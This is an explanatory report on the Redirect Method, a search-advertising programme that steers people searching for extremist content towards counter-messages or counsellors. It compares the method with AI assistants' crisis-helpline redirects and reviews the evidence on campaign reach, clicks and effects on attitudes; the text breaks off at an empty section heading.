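# The Redirect Method as a model for steering users of AI assistants away from harmful requests

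## What is the Redirect Method, and what is its counterpart in an AI assistant?

The Redirect Method is a programme that places advertisements on internet searches for extremist material. The advertisements usually lead to videos that argue against the extremist group, and sometimes to a service that offers help. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies, devised the method with Moonshot, a London firm that specialises in countering violent extremism. They first targeted the audience of the Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that then held territory in Iraq and Syria and was recruiting from abroad. Moonshot has since used the method against white supremacism, violent misogyny and disinformation, among other things.

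Companies that make AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to decide in advance how the assistant will respond when users say they want to hurt themselves or ask for help hurting somebody else. One possible response is a redirect, which offers the person a safer resource at that moment, such as a helpline. Several companies already do this for self-harm. ThroughLine, the New Zealand startup that supplies them with helplines, is working on a version for violent extremism, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). The Redirect Method is the natural precedent for such a tool.

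### Origins

The Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method*, an entry in a European Union collection of prevention practices, dates the initial project from August 2015 to March 2016. Most of that time was preparation, and the advertisements ran for eight weeks, from January to March 2016.

Preparation consisted mainly of talking to people who had joined ISIS or tried to. Yasmin Green, Jigsaw's head of research and development, described these conversations at a Washington panel, recorded in full in Brookings' *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016). One British girl, who tried to join at 16, had first heard of the group on the BBC. She did not trust the BBC, so she assumed the opposite of its reports must be true. Another girl had tried to go at 13, expecting a kind of Islamic Disneyworld. When Green asked about the beheadings, the girl said she had only looked at the things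 she liked. In Iraq, Green met young men who had believed ISIS was fighting for their rights and who lost their passports and phones on arrival.

Green concluded that many recruits had been badly informed, and that better information from a source they trusted might have stopped them. This is plausible, but defectors are an odd sample because they changed their minds. The information they say would have persuaded them may not persuade those who stayed.

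The interviews were also relevant to who should do the persuading. The State Department had already made its own videos for a 2013 campaign called "Think Again, Turn Away", but Richard Stengel, the under secretary in charge of such work, conceded on the same panel that the American government was not the best messenger for its own message. Jigsaw and Moonshot therefore searched YouTube for existing videos that could serve as counter-messages, meaning content that undermines an extremist message or offers an alternative to it. They chose 116 videos by more than 83 creators. The speakers were citizen journalists, imams and defectors, and many had never meant to take part in a campaign. Vidhya Ramalingam, Moonshot's other founder, explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google aims to disrupt the Islamic State propaganda machine* that the content had to be authentic and credible. Green's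 example was a 19-year-old woman living in poverty, whom nobody would suspect of an agenda, telling ISIS fighters to go back to God. Only the speakers were independent, since Jigsaw and its partners chose the videos and put them in order.

### How a campaign works

The method rests on the hypothesis that narratives refuting an extremist ideology can persuade people who are still researching it. Jigsaw's *Info Interventions* calls this period a "window of opportunity." A campaign tries to reach people in that window with a list of risky search phrases, an advertisement that each phrase triggers, and a destination for those who click.

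The keyword list is the hardest part to get right, because most people who search for a terrorist group have just seen it in the news. For the pilot, researchers studied ISIS's recruiting themes and vocabulary, and Green's team asked former supporters about their online habits. They looked for phrases that would distinguish sympathy from ordinary interest. The list included the slogan *baqiya wa tatamaddad* ("enduring and expanding") and terms that showed deference to the group or its caliph. It also included the names of ISIS media outlets, such as Al-Furqan, on the theory that people who look for ISIS's own productions probably distrust other media. The pilot used somewhat over 1,000 keywords. By 2022, Moonshot's databases held more than a million, across many ideologies.

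A later campaign treated very similar searches differently. From May to November 2019, Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that combats antisemitism, ran advertisements in every county of the United States. They targeted 17,134 keywords related to white supremacism and 85,327 related to Islamist extremism. One subject was *The Turner Diaries*, a novel by the white supremacist leader William Luther Pierce about a race war that ends with the extermination of everyone who is not white. According to the Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism*, which draws on a talk by two of the organisers, a search for "The Turner Diaries" triggered no advertisement, but a search for "Turner Diaries PDF" did because the organisers took it to show a clear intent to read the book.

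Requiring "PDF" in the search is meant to spare the student or journalist who just wants to know what the book is. But a historian who needs the text will also type "PDF", while a committed racist who already owns a copy will not. The organisers could infer from the longer phrase that someone intended to get the material, which is only some evidence of sympathy. They still preferred searches to social media posts as a signal, since people post with an audience in mind and search in private.

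Once the list exists, the campaign bids against other advertisers on Google for space beside the results of those searches, so its advertisement may not appear on all of them. In the 2019 campaign, the advertisement appeared just above the ordinary results, which the organisers left in place because they wanted to offer an alternative without censoring anything. The pilot also used image advertisements on other websites and short video advertisements that played before YouTube videos.

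Moonshot had the most trouble with the wording of its advertisements. Ross Frenett, its co-founder, told the Brookings audience that nobody in the target group would click on an advertisement explaining why they should not join ISIS. Dull or religious wording also did badly. The advertisements instead addressed questions that sympathisers were already asking, such as those about jihad or the state of the fighting, without sounding judgemental. The ones that drew the most clicks almost looked as if they might lead to ISIS material. One of the campaign's videos was ambiguous enough that several commenters asked whether it was an advertisement for ISIS.

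This is in some tension with another of the method's principles. Moonshot's *The Redirect Method* warns against "bait-and-switch" advertising, in which people click expecting one thing, get something very different, and leave. It recommends matching the content to the search. For instance, someone who searched for a fatwa on jihad in Syria reached videos on that subject that contradicted ISIS's position. Other playlists covered the group's religious legitimacy, military competence and record in government.

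The method can also direct people to support instead of an argument, in which case it resembles a crisis line. During the pilot, Moonshot ran a small test that showed advertisements about anxiety, depression and hopelessness to people who searched for high-risk ISIS terms. They were sometimes three times as likely to click as the general population. Frenett took this as a sign that ideology was only part of what drew people in. Moonshot has since directed some of the people who clicked on its advertisements to services that help people leave white supremacist movements.

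### What a campaign can measure

Advertising platforms supply a standard set of counts, including impressions and reach. An impression is one showing of an advertisement. In *The Counter-Narrative Monitoring & Evaluation Handbook*, a guide for campaigners published in 2016 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, Henry Tuck and Louis Reynolds caution against relying on impressions because one person can account for several and may notice none of them. They define reach separately, as the number of people who received at least one impression. Reach is usually an estimate. YouTube's advertising system, for example, counted browser cookies, so someone with a phone and a laptop could be counted as two people.

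The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. Google's *Click-through rate (CTR)* gives the example of 5 clicks on 100 impressions, a rate of 5%. In the pilot, the best advertisements had rates above 10% and the worst below 1%. Watch time is the total number of minutes viewers spend on the videos. A total of 100 minutes could mean that ten people watched for ten minutes each or that a hundred stopped after one, so watch time needs to be read with a measure of audience retention, such as the average time watched or the share of viewers still watching at a given point.

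None of these counts settles whether a campaign worked, because "worked" can mean four things. Take a man who searches for "Turner Diaries PDF":

- **Reach.** The advertisement appears on his screen.
- **Engagement.** He clicks on it and watches some of the video.
- **Changed belief.** He comes to doubt what he believed about race or about the movement.
- **Changed behaviour.** He stops looking for such books, leaves the group he had joined, or drops a plan to attack somebody.

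Tuck and Reynolds have three levels instead of four: awareness, engagement and impact, where impact covers any measurable change in knowledge, attitudes or behaviour attributable to the campaign. Splitting impact in two is useful here because belief and behaviour can change separately. A man may stop believing in the cause but stay in the group for his friends, or keep all his opinions but decide that acting on them is not worth going to prison.

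Engagement is an equally poor measure of belief. Frenett reported that viewers who gave the pilot's videos a thumbs-down still tended to watch to the end and go on to the next one. He found this encouraging because it suggested that hostile people will engage, but it also means that people can watch for a long time and still dislike what they see. To credit a campaign with any change, an evaluator also needs to know what similar people did without it, and counts of clicks or minutes watched don't include that information.

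### The same parts in an AI assistant

An assistant's redirect has a signal, a message and a safer resource, just as a search campaign has a keyword, an advertisement and a destination. In Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, the signal comes from a classifier, a small AI model that scans the conversation for signs of risk. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* lists possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm as examples of what the classifier flags. The message is a banner, and the resource is a helpline chosen for the user's location from ThroughLine's network, which has 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to Reuters.

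The organisers of the 2019 campaign wrote their keyword rule to exclude people who were merely curious, whereas Anthropic accepts that novelists and others in no danger will see its banner. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. Users can dismiss the banner for about two hours. An unneeded helpline number is a minor imposition. An advertisement that treats a historian as a potential extremist is arguably a greater one, and a similar message in a private conversation would be more intrusive still.

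In addition to the banner, the assistant itself reads the message and replies to it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings of users who write about self-harm and to steer them towards help, according to the company's *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* adds that if the user asks for instructions, the model is trained to refuse, turn to a safer response and show local crisis resources. A search advertiser has no equivalent of this reply, and most of the structural differences between the Redirect Method and its counterpart in an assistant follow from that.

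| | Search advertisement | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A search phrase on a list drawn up beforehand | The user's message and the conversation around it |
| Control of the answer | The advertiser buys space beside results it does not control | The maker trains the model that writes the answer |
| The material requested | Remains in the results, just below the advertisement | The maker can have the model withhold it |
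| Who addresses the user | Outside speakers in existing videos, or a support service | The assistant, and then a helpline if the user contacts one |
| After the first contact | Ends unless the person clicks | Can continue for as long as the user keeps writing |

The advertiser's lack of control was partly a choice. Jigsaw belongs to the company that runs the search engine, but The Christian Science Monitor reported that Google had no plans to build the method into search itself. Jigsaw hoped that community groups would adopt the method, so it used only tools that any of them could buy. The maker of an AI assistant cannot give up control in the same way, because whatever the model writes in reply to a dangerous request, including a refusal, is the company's own product.

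An assistant can refuse a request without redirecting the user. Elliot Taylor, who founded ThroughLine, told Reuters that when an assistant shuts down a conversation in which somebody has disclosed a crisis, nobody else knows that it happened and the person may still be without support. By contrast, a searcher who ignores an advertisement still has the extremist material on the screen.

The chance to continue the conversation matters most to researchers who work on extremism. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, describes a click on an advertisement as a "single-touch" interaction, which can interrupt somebody but does not build the trust that a lasting change of mind seems to require. A chatbot could in principle return to the same doubts over many exchanges and then bring in a human counsellor. ThroughLine's planned tool would probably work similarly,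 combining a specially trained chatbot for people who show signs of extremism with referrals to offline services. In April 2026 the company was testing the technology and had not set a release date.

The advertising measures carry over with small changes. Each appearance of a banner counts as an impression, and a tap on the helpline link counts as a click. The maker also has a record of what the user writes next, which Moonshot never had. That record doesn't cover what the user says to the helpline, since helplines generally keep their conversations confidential.

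## What did the Redirect Method campaigns achieve?

In most campaigns, people clicked on the advertisement 1% to 4% of the times it was shown, and those who clicked watched a little over a minute of video on average. Two programmes offered a counsellor instead of videos, and each produced four or five conversations for every 10,000 times its advertisement was shown. Nearly all of these numbers come from Moonshot or its partners, who had an interest in the campaigns' success.

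Moonshot had used the method in more than 39 countries and 24 languages by 2022, according to its entry for the Radicalisation Awareness Network. The most detailed figures are for the ISIS pilot and later campaigns in the United States, Canada and Australia.

### Campaigns that led to videos

The ISIS pilot has the largest headline figures. Jigsaw reports that the pilot reached 320,000 people in eight weeks and served 500,000 minutes of video. Sources differ on what those 320,000 people did. The Intercept's *Google Program to Deradicalize Jihadis Will Be Used for Right-Wing American Extremists* described them as people who received advertisements, which is what "reach" normally means. Quartz, which put the click-through rate at 9%, wrote that more than 300,000 people had found their way to the videos. Green told the Brookings audience that the number was an estimate, and when the moderator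 asked why all these people had clicked, she did not correct him.

It matters whether the pilot's 320,000 people clicked an advertisement or only saw one, because 500,000 minutes comes to 94 seconds per person. In two later campaigns, people watched for about 80 seconds per click. If all 320,000 clicked, the pilot's viewers behaved much like those in the later campaigns. If most only saw an advertisement, the minority who clicked must have watched for far longer or come back several times. The pilot's video advertisements might also have added to the total. Either way, the 320,000 figure is a poor basis for calculating a rate.

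Moonshot's next large campaign, in the United States in 2017, was smaller than the previous one, and its organisers reported clicks separately. The Gen Next Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, funded it, and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, evaluated it in 2018. The advertisements appeared on searches such as "how to join ISIS" and on calls to kill Jews. According to Axios' *'Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018), Moonshot diverted 1,300 people in 56,000 attempts, a rate of 2.3%. *If you Google 'how to join ISIS'* (Atkinson, 2018) put the click rate for the advertisements related to jihadism at about 3%.

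Demand for the material rose and fell with the news. In the days after the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, searches for how to join the Ku Klux Klan rose by 800%, and Moonshot responded by buying advertisements beside the results. Advertisers can react within days, which is an advantage over most prevention work, but many of the extra searches after a news event probably come from people who are only following the news.

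The 2019 campaign with the ADL received over 200,000 ad impressions. ADL's *"Redirect Method" Yields Valuable Insights for Countering Online Extremism* reports that the ads aimed at white supremacism accounted for 179,684 of these and received 4,295 clicks, a rate of 2.4%. In August, a gunman who had published a white nationalist manifesto attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. Impressions for white supremacist searches then rose by 104% and clicks by 59%. ADL took the extra clicks as a sign that the campaign may have blunted some of the gunman's influence, but the click-through rate fell by about a fifth because impressions rose more than clicks.

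Viewers in the white supremacist part of the campaign watched 5,509 minutes of video, or 77 seconds per click. The part aimed at Islamist extremism drew just over 500 clicks and 534 minutes. Together, the two parts drew about 100 hours of viewing across the United States in six months. According to the Washington Institute's summary of their talk, the organisers argued that people could have spent this time on extremist content instead. That may be true of some viewers, but others may have watched for a minute and then gone back to the search results, where the material they wanted was still available. The organisers also admitted that they did not know whether people were "hate watching".

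MediaPost's *Startup Uses Paid Search To Redirect Extremist Terms In Google, Counter Radicalism* reported that Moonshot had meanwhile gone from 48 advertisements to 1,064 and from five playlists to 86. Moonshot wanted this variety because it expected people to stay longer with content close to what they had searched for, which was also why it advised against bait-and-switch advertising.

Moonshot tested that idea in Canada with a government-funded campaign from 21 February 2019 to 23 March 2020. *Redirect Method Canada* (2021) reports 171,382 impressions, 2,583 clicks and 3,960 video views totalling 58 hours. During an experimental phase, the company wrote more closely targeted advertisements and playlists, but viewing showed no statistically significant increase. Playlists on particular conspiracy theories, such as the "Great Replacement", did not significantly increase viewing time either,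 although people had searched for such theories more than 25,000 times.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this result, since an advertiser has little reason to report that its more elaborate product did no better. The result does not refute the matching principle, because the ordinary playlists were already somewhat related to the search and the test only compared a close match with a closer one. Each version also received so few clicks that Moonshot could have missed a modest benefit. Still, this campaign does not support the assumption that a more personal redirect must be more effective.

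Expanding the keyword list helped the Canadian campaign more than any other change. Moonshot credits the longer list with a large increase in impressions and clicks during the last six months. A longer list lets a campaign reach more people, but it doesn't make each person more likely to click or keep watching.

The subject of the search made a much bigger difference than the tailoring. People looking for far-right groups clicked on 4.1% of impressions, while those looking for far-right music clicked on 0.33%, or 69 times in 20,625. Yet viewers watched the music playlists longest, for an average of 104 seconds compared with 66 for playlists generally. Clicks and watch time would therefore lead a campaign manager to opposite conclusions about whether music is a good way to reach this audience. Perhaps most people who search for a band want to hear that band, and the few who accept a substitute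 are unusually open to one.

During the 2020 presidential election in the United States, Moonshot and the ADL used the same approach against conspiracy theories and threats of violence. Searches that included the phrase "kill Mitch McConnell" (McConnell was the Republican leader in the Senate) led to a local news presenter who asked viewers to think about their mental health. A search for how to make a Molotov cocktail led to a video on how rhetoric makes violence seem normal. ADL (2021) reports that the campaign "safeguarded" more than 34,000 searches between September and December, which in Moonshot's usage means only that an advertisement appeared beside the results. It also reports that people watched the recommended content for more than 33 hours, an average of about three and a half seconds per search.

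In all of these campaigns, an outsider bought space on someone else's search page. But YouTube controls its own search, and in July 2017 it added a version of the method there. It announced that people who searched for certain keywords would see a playlist of videos debunking extremist recruitment, and that it would measure success by how much people engaged with the videos.

On 3 and 4 April 2018, researchers at the Counter Extremism Project, an American organisation that presses technology companies to remove extremist content, searched YouTube for four terms that the Redirect Method treats as signs of sympathy for ISIS. They reviewed the 710 videos that came up. According to CBS News' *YouTube's efforts to combat extremist videos falling short, researchers say*, 53 of the videos contained extremist propaganda or violence and only 15 contained a counter-message. One of the terms, the Arabic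 name for the Islamic State, brought up no counter-messages. Little of the extremist material came from ISIS itself, and much of it was combat footage and montages without official branding.

The researchers repeated the exercise in August with six terms. Of the 649 videos they found, 36 were extremist and 9 were counter-messages, and Counter Extremism Project's *Counter-Narrative Videos Found on YouTube Decreased Since April* presented this as evidence that the programme had not improved. The share of counter-messages fell from 2.1% to 1.4%, but the share of extremist videos also fell, from 7.5% to 5.5%, and the change of search terms makes both comparisons doubtful. YouTube had also started with English keywords and promised other languages later, so the Arabic searches may have tested a feature that did not yet exist in Arabic. The tests show that harmful material can remain easier to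 find than the alternative even when a company owns the search engine and has announced a redirect, but they cannot show how many people watched either.

### Campaigns that led to people

During the pilot, Moonshot noticed that people searching for ISIS material were unusually likely to click on advertisements about mental health, and it tried them again in the 2017 campaign. Axios reports that the people Moonshot targeted clicked on such advertisements 48% more often than a control group, and that those searching for the most violent content did so 115% more often. Atkinson gives the 48% figure for people searching for far-right topics in particular. Moonshot read these results as a sign of unmet need. That is probably part of the explanation, but people who search for violent material may click on more advertisements of every kind. A comparison with their response to an unrelated advertisement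 would have helped to rule that out.

Facebook was the first big platform to act on the idea. In 2019 it began to show a prompt to people who searched for any of 191 terms, such as "heil hitler" or "atomwaffen", the name of a neo-Nazi network. The prompt warned that the words might be connected to dangerous groups and linked to an organisation that helps people leave such groups, which was Life After Hate in the United States and Exit Australia in Australia. Exit Australia's founder, Matthew Quinn, once led a white supremacist gang, and he told The Sydney Morning Herald that he wanted to help people who were stuck as he had been (*Former extremist teams up with Facebook to help users avoid the recruitment 'rabbit hole'*, 2019).

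Facebook hired Moonshot to evaluate the pilot. The summary of Moonshot's *Facebook Redirect Programme* dates the American launch to May 2019 and the Australian one to September, although Life After Hate had announced the arrangement in late March. The evaluation covers only part of the time after the launches. Gizmodo Australia gives the period as November 2019 to March 2020 but also calls it three months, so its exact length is uncertain.

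In that period Facebook showed the prompt 57,523 times. People clicked on it 2,288 times (4.0%), and 25 of them went on to talk to one of the two organisations. Moonshot called the programme "broadly successful" and recommended more keywords, better wording for the prompt, and special pages on the partners' websites for visitors from Facebook. The special pages address the step that lost the largest share of people, since almost 99% of the clicks led to no conversation. A visitor who has just searched for a neo-Nazi slogan may well not see what a charity's general home page has to do with him.

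Facebook expanded the programme before anyone knew whether the conversations had helped. Moonshot then worked with Facebook to extend it to Indonesia and Germany, according to Moonshot's *A global perspective*. Facebook later added Pakistan and the United Kingdom, where it works with Exit UK, according to Counter Terror Business' *Facebook introduces new initiative to combat extremism*. Facebook also used the same tools for searches about QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret cabal controls the American government.

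Moonshot followed people a little further in a Canadian pilot, which it ran from April 2021 to March 2022 with two teams of therapists and social workers, ETA in Ontario and RAPS in Quebec. For six months, it advertised the teams' services to people looking at violent far-right content or at content made by "incels", men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners and often blame women for it. Moonshot's *Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec* reports 44,508 ad impressions, 786 visits to the teams' websites and 22 people who started a conversation with a counsellor. Four of them registered as clients and stayed in touch for several months, and others received counselling online without registering. The practitioners judged that at least one client who had at first spoken of violent impulses found more hopeful alternatives.

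Of the 786 visitors, Moonshot identified 26 who had been watching influential incel channels on YouTube and 39 who had searched Google for high-risk terms such as "1488 tattoos", a reference to a neo-Nazi code. Together, these groups made up 8% of the visitors. The practitioners reported conspiracy theories and extreme misogyny among the people who contacted them, but said that not everyone was at high risk.

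Loneliness was the most commonly identified grievance. Clients also talked about unemployment, addiction, depression and other troubles that are common well outside extremist movements. The advertising results weakly support the importance of loneliness. Viewers of incel content clicked on 2.4% of impressions of advertisements about isolation, about twice the rate for other themes, but the difference was not statistically significant. RAPS thought the offer of a non-judgemental conversation also mattered, because clients could see that they were not calling an emergency service and so were willing to talk about their distress.

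The teams also found that 64% of the people who made contact did so in the evening, at night or at the weekend. ETA's staff considered it critical to respond after hours because of the safety risk, and all the partners said quick replies were one of the most important factors in keeping people engaged.

Capacity was the other constraint. More than 80% of the 22 contacts came in the last two months of the campaign, and ETA said that it could not have supported all 15 of its clients if they had texted on the same day. Fifteen people is a very small number for online advertising. If the earlier Canadian campaign had led to counsellors and produced conversations at the same rate, its 171,382 impressions would have brought in about 85 people. Moonshot's partners suggested stepped care, in which people in acute crisis get a dedicated caseworker and people with a tentative interest get lighter support.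 That would let the same staff help more people, but a platform still has to find out how many people a service can take before sending them there.

Moonshot has since brought this model to New Zealand through a website called Your Turn to Talk. In early 2026, a member of the public asked the government, among other things, whether the programme had led to any personal interventions. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) answered this and most of the other questions by referring the person to Moonshot's own report, *Somewhere Trusted to Turn*, so the government relied on the company's account of the programme's results.

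### The rate at each step

The table shows the main campaigns from the first showing of an ad to the last recorded step. Percentages in brackets give the share that continued from the previous step, and dashes mark missing figures. The 2019 row covers only the part of the American campaign aimed at white supremacism, for which ADL gave exact numbers.

| Campaign | Showings | Clicks or site visits | What followed | Per 10,000 showings |
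|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Led to videos** | | | | |
| ISIS pilot, 2016 | 320,000 people (estimate) | — | 500,000 minutes watched | — |
| United States, 2017 | 56,000 | 1,300 (2.3%) | — | — |
| United States, 2019 | 179,684 | 4,295 (2.4%) | 5,509 minutes (77 seconds per click) | 307 minutes |
| Canada, 2019–20 | 171,382 | 2,583 (1.5%) | 58 hours (81 seconds per click) | 203 minutes |
| United States election, 2020 | 34,000 | — | 33 hours | 582 minutes |
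| **Led to people** | | | | |
| Facebook, 2019–20 | 57,523 | 2,288 (4.0%) | 25 conversations (1.1%) | 4.3 conversations |
| Ontario and Quebec, 2021–22 | 44,508 | 786 (1.8%) | 22 conversations (2.8%), then 4 registered clients (18%) | 4.9 conversations, 0.9 clients |

The two referral programmes produced nearly the same number of conversations per showing. Facebook's prompt drew more than twice as many clicks per showing, but visitors to the Canadian websites were more than twice as likely to start a conversation. A prompt at the top of a platform's own search results may attract casual clicks, whereas somebody who responds to an advertisement about loneliness already has some idea of what is on offer. The similarity in the overall rates could also be due to chance, since they are based on only 25 conversations for Facebook and 22 for Ontario and Quebec. The usual margin of error runs from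 about 3 to 6 per 10,000 for Facebook and from about 3 to 7 for Ontario and Quebec.

These are rates per showing, and the rate per person is unknown. Moonshot's Canadian report lists its 171,382 impressions under the heading "Searched" and describes them as Google users, but one user can search many times. In one week in Edmonton, eight searches for a PDF of a white supremacist tract all came from the same postal district, and they seem more likely to have come from one person than from eight neighbours. Repeat searches make a programme look less effective than it was. If the average person saw Facebook's prompt three times, it reached about 19,000 people, and 25 conversations would be 13 for every 10,000 of them. Facebook could presumably have counted people, since its users are logged in when they search.

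The rows also don't measure quite the same thing. Facebook showed its prompts only on its own search page. The Ontario and Quebec total combines 13,800 Google searches with YouTube advertisements and image advertisements on other websites, where people are not looking for anything in particular and tend to ignore what they see. Advertisers also judge YouTube videos by "view rate", the share of impressions that led somebody to watch the advertisement. Moonshot's view rate was 41.9% on five prominent incel channels, compared with 13.4% for its YouTube campaign as a whole. View rates can't be compared with click-through rates, because a person can watch an advertisement without clicking through to the website it promotes.

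The choice of keywords and languages can move a campaign's average just as much. In Canada, Arabic searches related to ISIS and al-Qaeda had a click-through rate of 8.1%, and French ones had a rate of 1.0%. That gap is wider than the gap between any two campaigns in the table, so a campaign could raise its average by adding Arabic keywords. Such averages can also be unreliable. Moonshot's summary gives an "overall average" click-through rate of 1.7% for Canada, but 2,583 clicks on 171,382 impressions is 1.5%.

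Comparisons with commercial advertising are no more reliable. Axios reported that the 2017 campaign did 20% better than the average advertisement on Google search, which implies an average click-through rate of about 1.9%. Moonshot's Canadian report uses an average of 3.17%, which is higher than the rates for the American campaigns of 2017 and 2019 and the Canadian one. In its entry for the Radicalisation Awareness Network, Moonshot calls such comparisons problematic because the goals differ so much. A shoe shop advertises to people who already want shoes, while these campaigns try to get people to click on content that opposes what they were searching for.

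Whether four or five conversations per 10,000 showings is a good result depends on who saw the prompt. Many people who search for neo-Nazi terms are merely curious and do not need a counsellor. If one showing in a hundred went to someone who might want help to leave a movement, 10,000 showings would include 100 such chances, and turning four or five of them into conversations would be respectable for an unsolicited message. If the share was one in five, the programmes missed nearly everyone they were meant to help. Moonshot acknowledges that a Google search does not reveal a person's intent, so its records cannot show which share is closer to the truth.

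## Did the campaigns change beliefs or behaviour?

No published evaluation of the Redirect Method has measured whether it changed what people believed or did. RAND's evaluation covered only clicks and viewing time. Other researchers have tracked attitudes or behaviour after different kinds of counter-message and mostly found small effects. In two of the larger studies, the benefit was smaller or undetectable among the people of most concern.

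### RAND's evaluation

For RAND's 2018 report, Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein used the counts that Google gives every advertiser. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?*, people clicked on 3.2% of impressions of the ads against violent jihadism and 2.2% of those against the far right. Helmus and Klein compared these rates with an average of 3.2% from the analytics firm WordStream and concluded that the campaign did about as well as most advertising. People who clicked watched for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist, and ten seconds is too short to hear much of an argument.

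Chicago Policy Review dates the campaign RAND evaluated to 2015 and 2016, when Moonshot ran the ISIS pilot, but the pilot did not target the far right. The figures fit the 2017 American campaign, which covered both ISIS and the far right. If they do come from that campaign, RAND did not evaluate the pilot, and the evidence for the pilot's results is Jigsaw's own account.

Helmus and Klein acknowledged that they had not assessed the videos' effect on attitudes or behaviour. They suggested that a campaign could put a phone number or a "learn more" link beside the advertisement or video and count the people who used it. Facebook and Moonshot's Canadian partners later did something similar by counting conversations with counsellors. Talking to a stranger takes more resolve than clicking, so it is better evidence that a person wants to change. But some of those people may have wanted help before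 they saw the advertisement, and the count excludes anyone who changes their mind without telling a counsellor.

Another suggestion was to compare what people post online before and after they click. But people probably search for extremist material when their interest is unusually high, so their posts might become milder afterwards even without a campaign. An evaluator would therefore also need to follow people who made the same searches but saw no advertisement. Helmus and Klein also proposed asking former extremists to judge how the audience would respond, or analysing viewers' comments. Both methods would cost little, but former extremists have already changed their minds, and most viewers never comment.

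### What a click can mean

The playlists in RAND's evaluation had ambiguous titles, such as "The Truth About Jihad" and "Fight for Your Culture?", and Google's click counts don't show why someone clicked. Someone looking for ISIS propaganda might click on "The Truth About Jihad" because they mistake it for propaganda. A student might click out of curiosity, an opponent of the message to jeer at it, and someone who already has doubts in the hope of hearing them put into words.

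Ambiguous wording helps an advertisement attract extremists, but it also makes their clicks less informative. Clicking on "Get help leaving ISIS" shows some interest in leaving, whereas someone who clicks on "The Truth About Jihad" may not have known that the video would contradict their views.

A campaign can also hold viewers' attention after the click without winning their agreement. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Impact of Counter Narratives* (2016) evaluates three campaigns that Jigsaw ran with the Against Violent Extremism network. One of them, ExitUSA, used videos by Life After Hate, which later became Facebook's American partner. *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) summarises the results. ExitUSA kept people watching better than the other campaigns did, but only 32% of its 139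 comments were supportive. Another campaign, Average Mohamed, had more views, and 66% of its 305 comments were supportive.

ISD's *Let's Talk* is more hopeful about ExitUSA. It describes both constructive and antagonistic exchanges with users who clearly held neo-Nazi views, and it treats sustained engagement as a sign that the videos had made people consider other viewpoints. The exchanges show that the campaign reached some of its intended audience, which a click-through rate can't establish. They don't show that those people came to doubt their beliefs, since a committed neo-Nazi may argue at length just to practise defending his views.

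### Effects on attitudes

Treacy and colleagues looked for every public evaluation of a live counter-messaging campaign against terrorism or violent extremism. They searched nine databases and the websites of 62 organisations, and by mid-2023 had found 30 reports on 25 campaigns. They rated 21 of the reports as low quality, eight as moderate and one as high. In 14 reports, the conclusions were overstated or did not match the results. Several campaigns also seemed to have reached people who already opposed extremist violence, in which case even an enthusiastic response would be weak evidence of a change in beliefs or behaviour.

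Only three of the 30 evaluations directly measured changes in attitudes to extremism or extremist groups. Two found no significant difference, and the third found that some attitudes improved while others got worse. None of the 30 was designed to measure actual behaviour. RAND's evaluation of the Redirect Method, which is not among the 30, did not directly measure changes in attitudes either.

The one high-quality report describes a randomised field experiment with a radio drama in West Africa. Listeners were slightly less inclined to justify violence than the comparison group (1.42 against 1.47 on the study's scale). They were also more likely to say they would work with the police (63% against 58%). The two groups' attitudes to extremism itself did not differ.

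RAND later ran randomised trials for the US State Department. In Indonesia, it recruited young people through Facebook and randomly assigned them to look at posts against violent extremism or at other content. RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* calls this the first randomised trial of such an online social media campaign. Treacy and colleagues report that the campaign had significant negative effects on some items, including ones about living in separate communities and judging people by their appearance. A trial of a Nigerian radio talk show, *Ina Mafita*, found almost no significant effects, although listeners came to place more importance on being a role model. In both trials, people in the control group may have come across the campaign anyway, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

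The campaign in the review that most resembles the Redirect Method was a website run by a group called CAPE, which appeared near the top of Google's results for far-right keywords. It had more than 22,000 users between 2013 and 2015. About half of a small sample said the site had helped them reconsider getting more involved in the far right, but the evaluation had no comparison group and the reviewers rated it as low quality. The site's popular articles discussed people's personal reasons for joining rather than rebutting ideological claims. This fits Moonshot's later move towards advertisements about loneliness and distress.

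Research in schools, universities and online panels has been more controlled. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies from 2000 to 2018, 12 of them randomised trials, and found a small beneficial effect across all outcomes combined. Counter-narratives reduced hostility towards other groups and favouritism towards one's own, but did not clearly reduce implicit bias.

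The effect also varied by technique. Examples of people who contradicted a stereotype reduced the risk factors overall, as did alternative accounts of events and "inoculation", which prepares people to argue against a message. Persuasion had no significant effect. This counts slightly against videos that mainly argue against an ideology, though the Redirect Method's playlists also included defectors' stories and reports of life under ISIS.

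Carthy and colleagues describe the evidence on the intention to act violently as sparse and discouraging. Counter-messages may not prevent violence, or these studies may have had little chance of showing that they do. Most participants were university or school students, and presumably very few intended to hurt anyone to begin with.

Agreeing with a counter-message may not change much either. Treacy and colleagues report that in a 2023 trial in the Middle East and North Africa, people who saw counter-narratives agreed with the messages more than the control group did, but their agreement had no significant link to outcomes related to extremism. A viewer can accept that ISIS is cruel and still think violence is justified when someone else commits it.

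### Effects on behaviour

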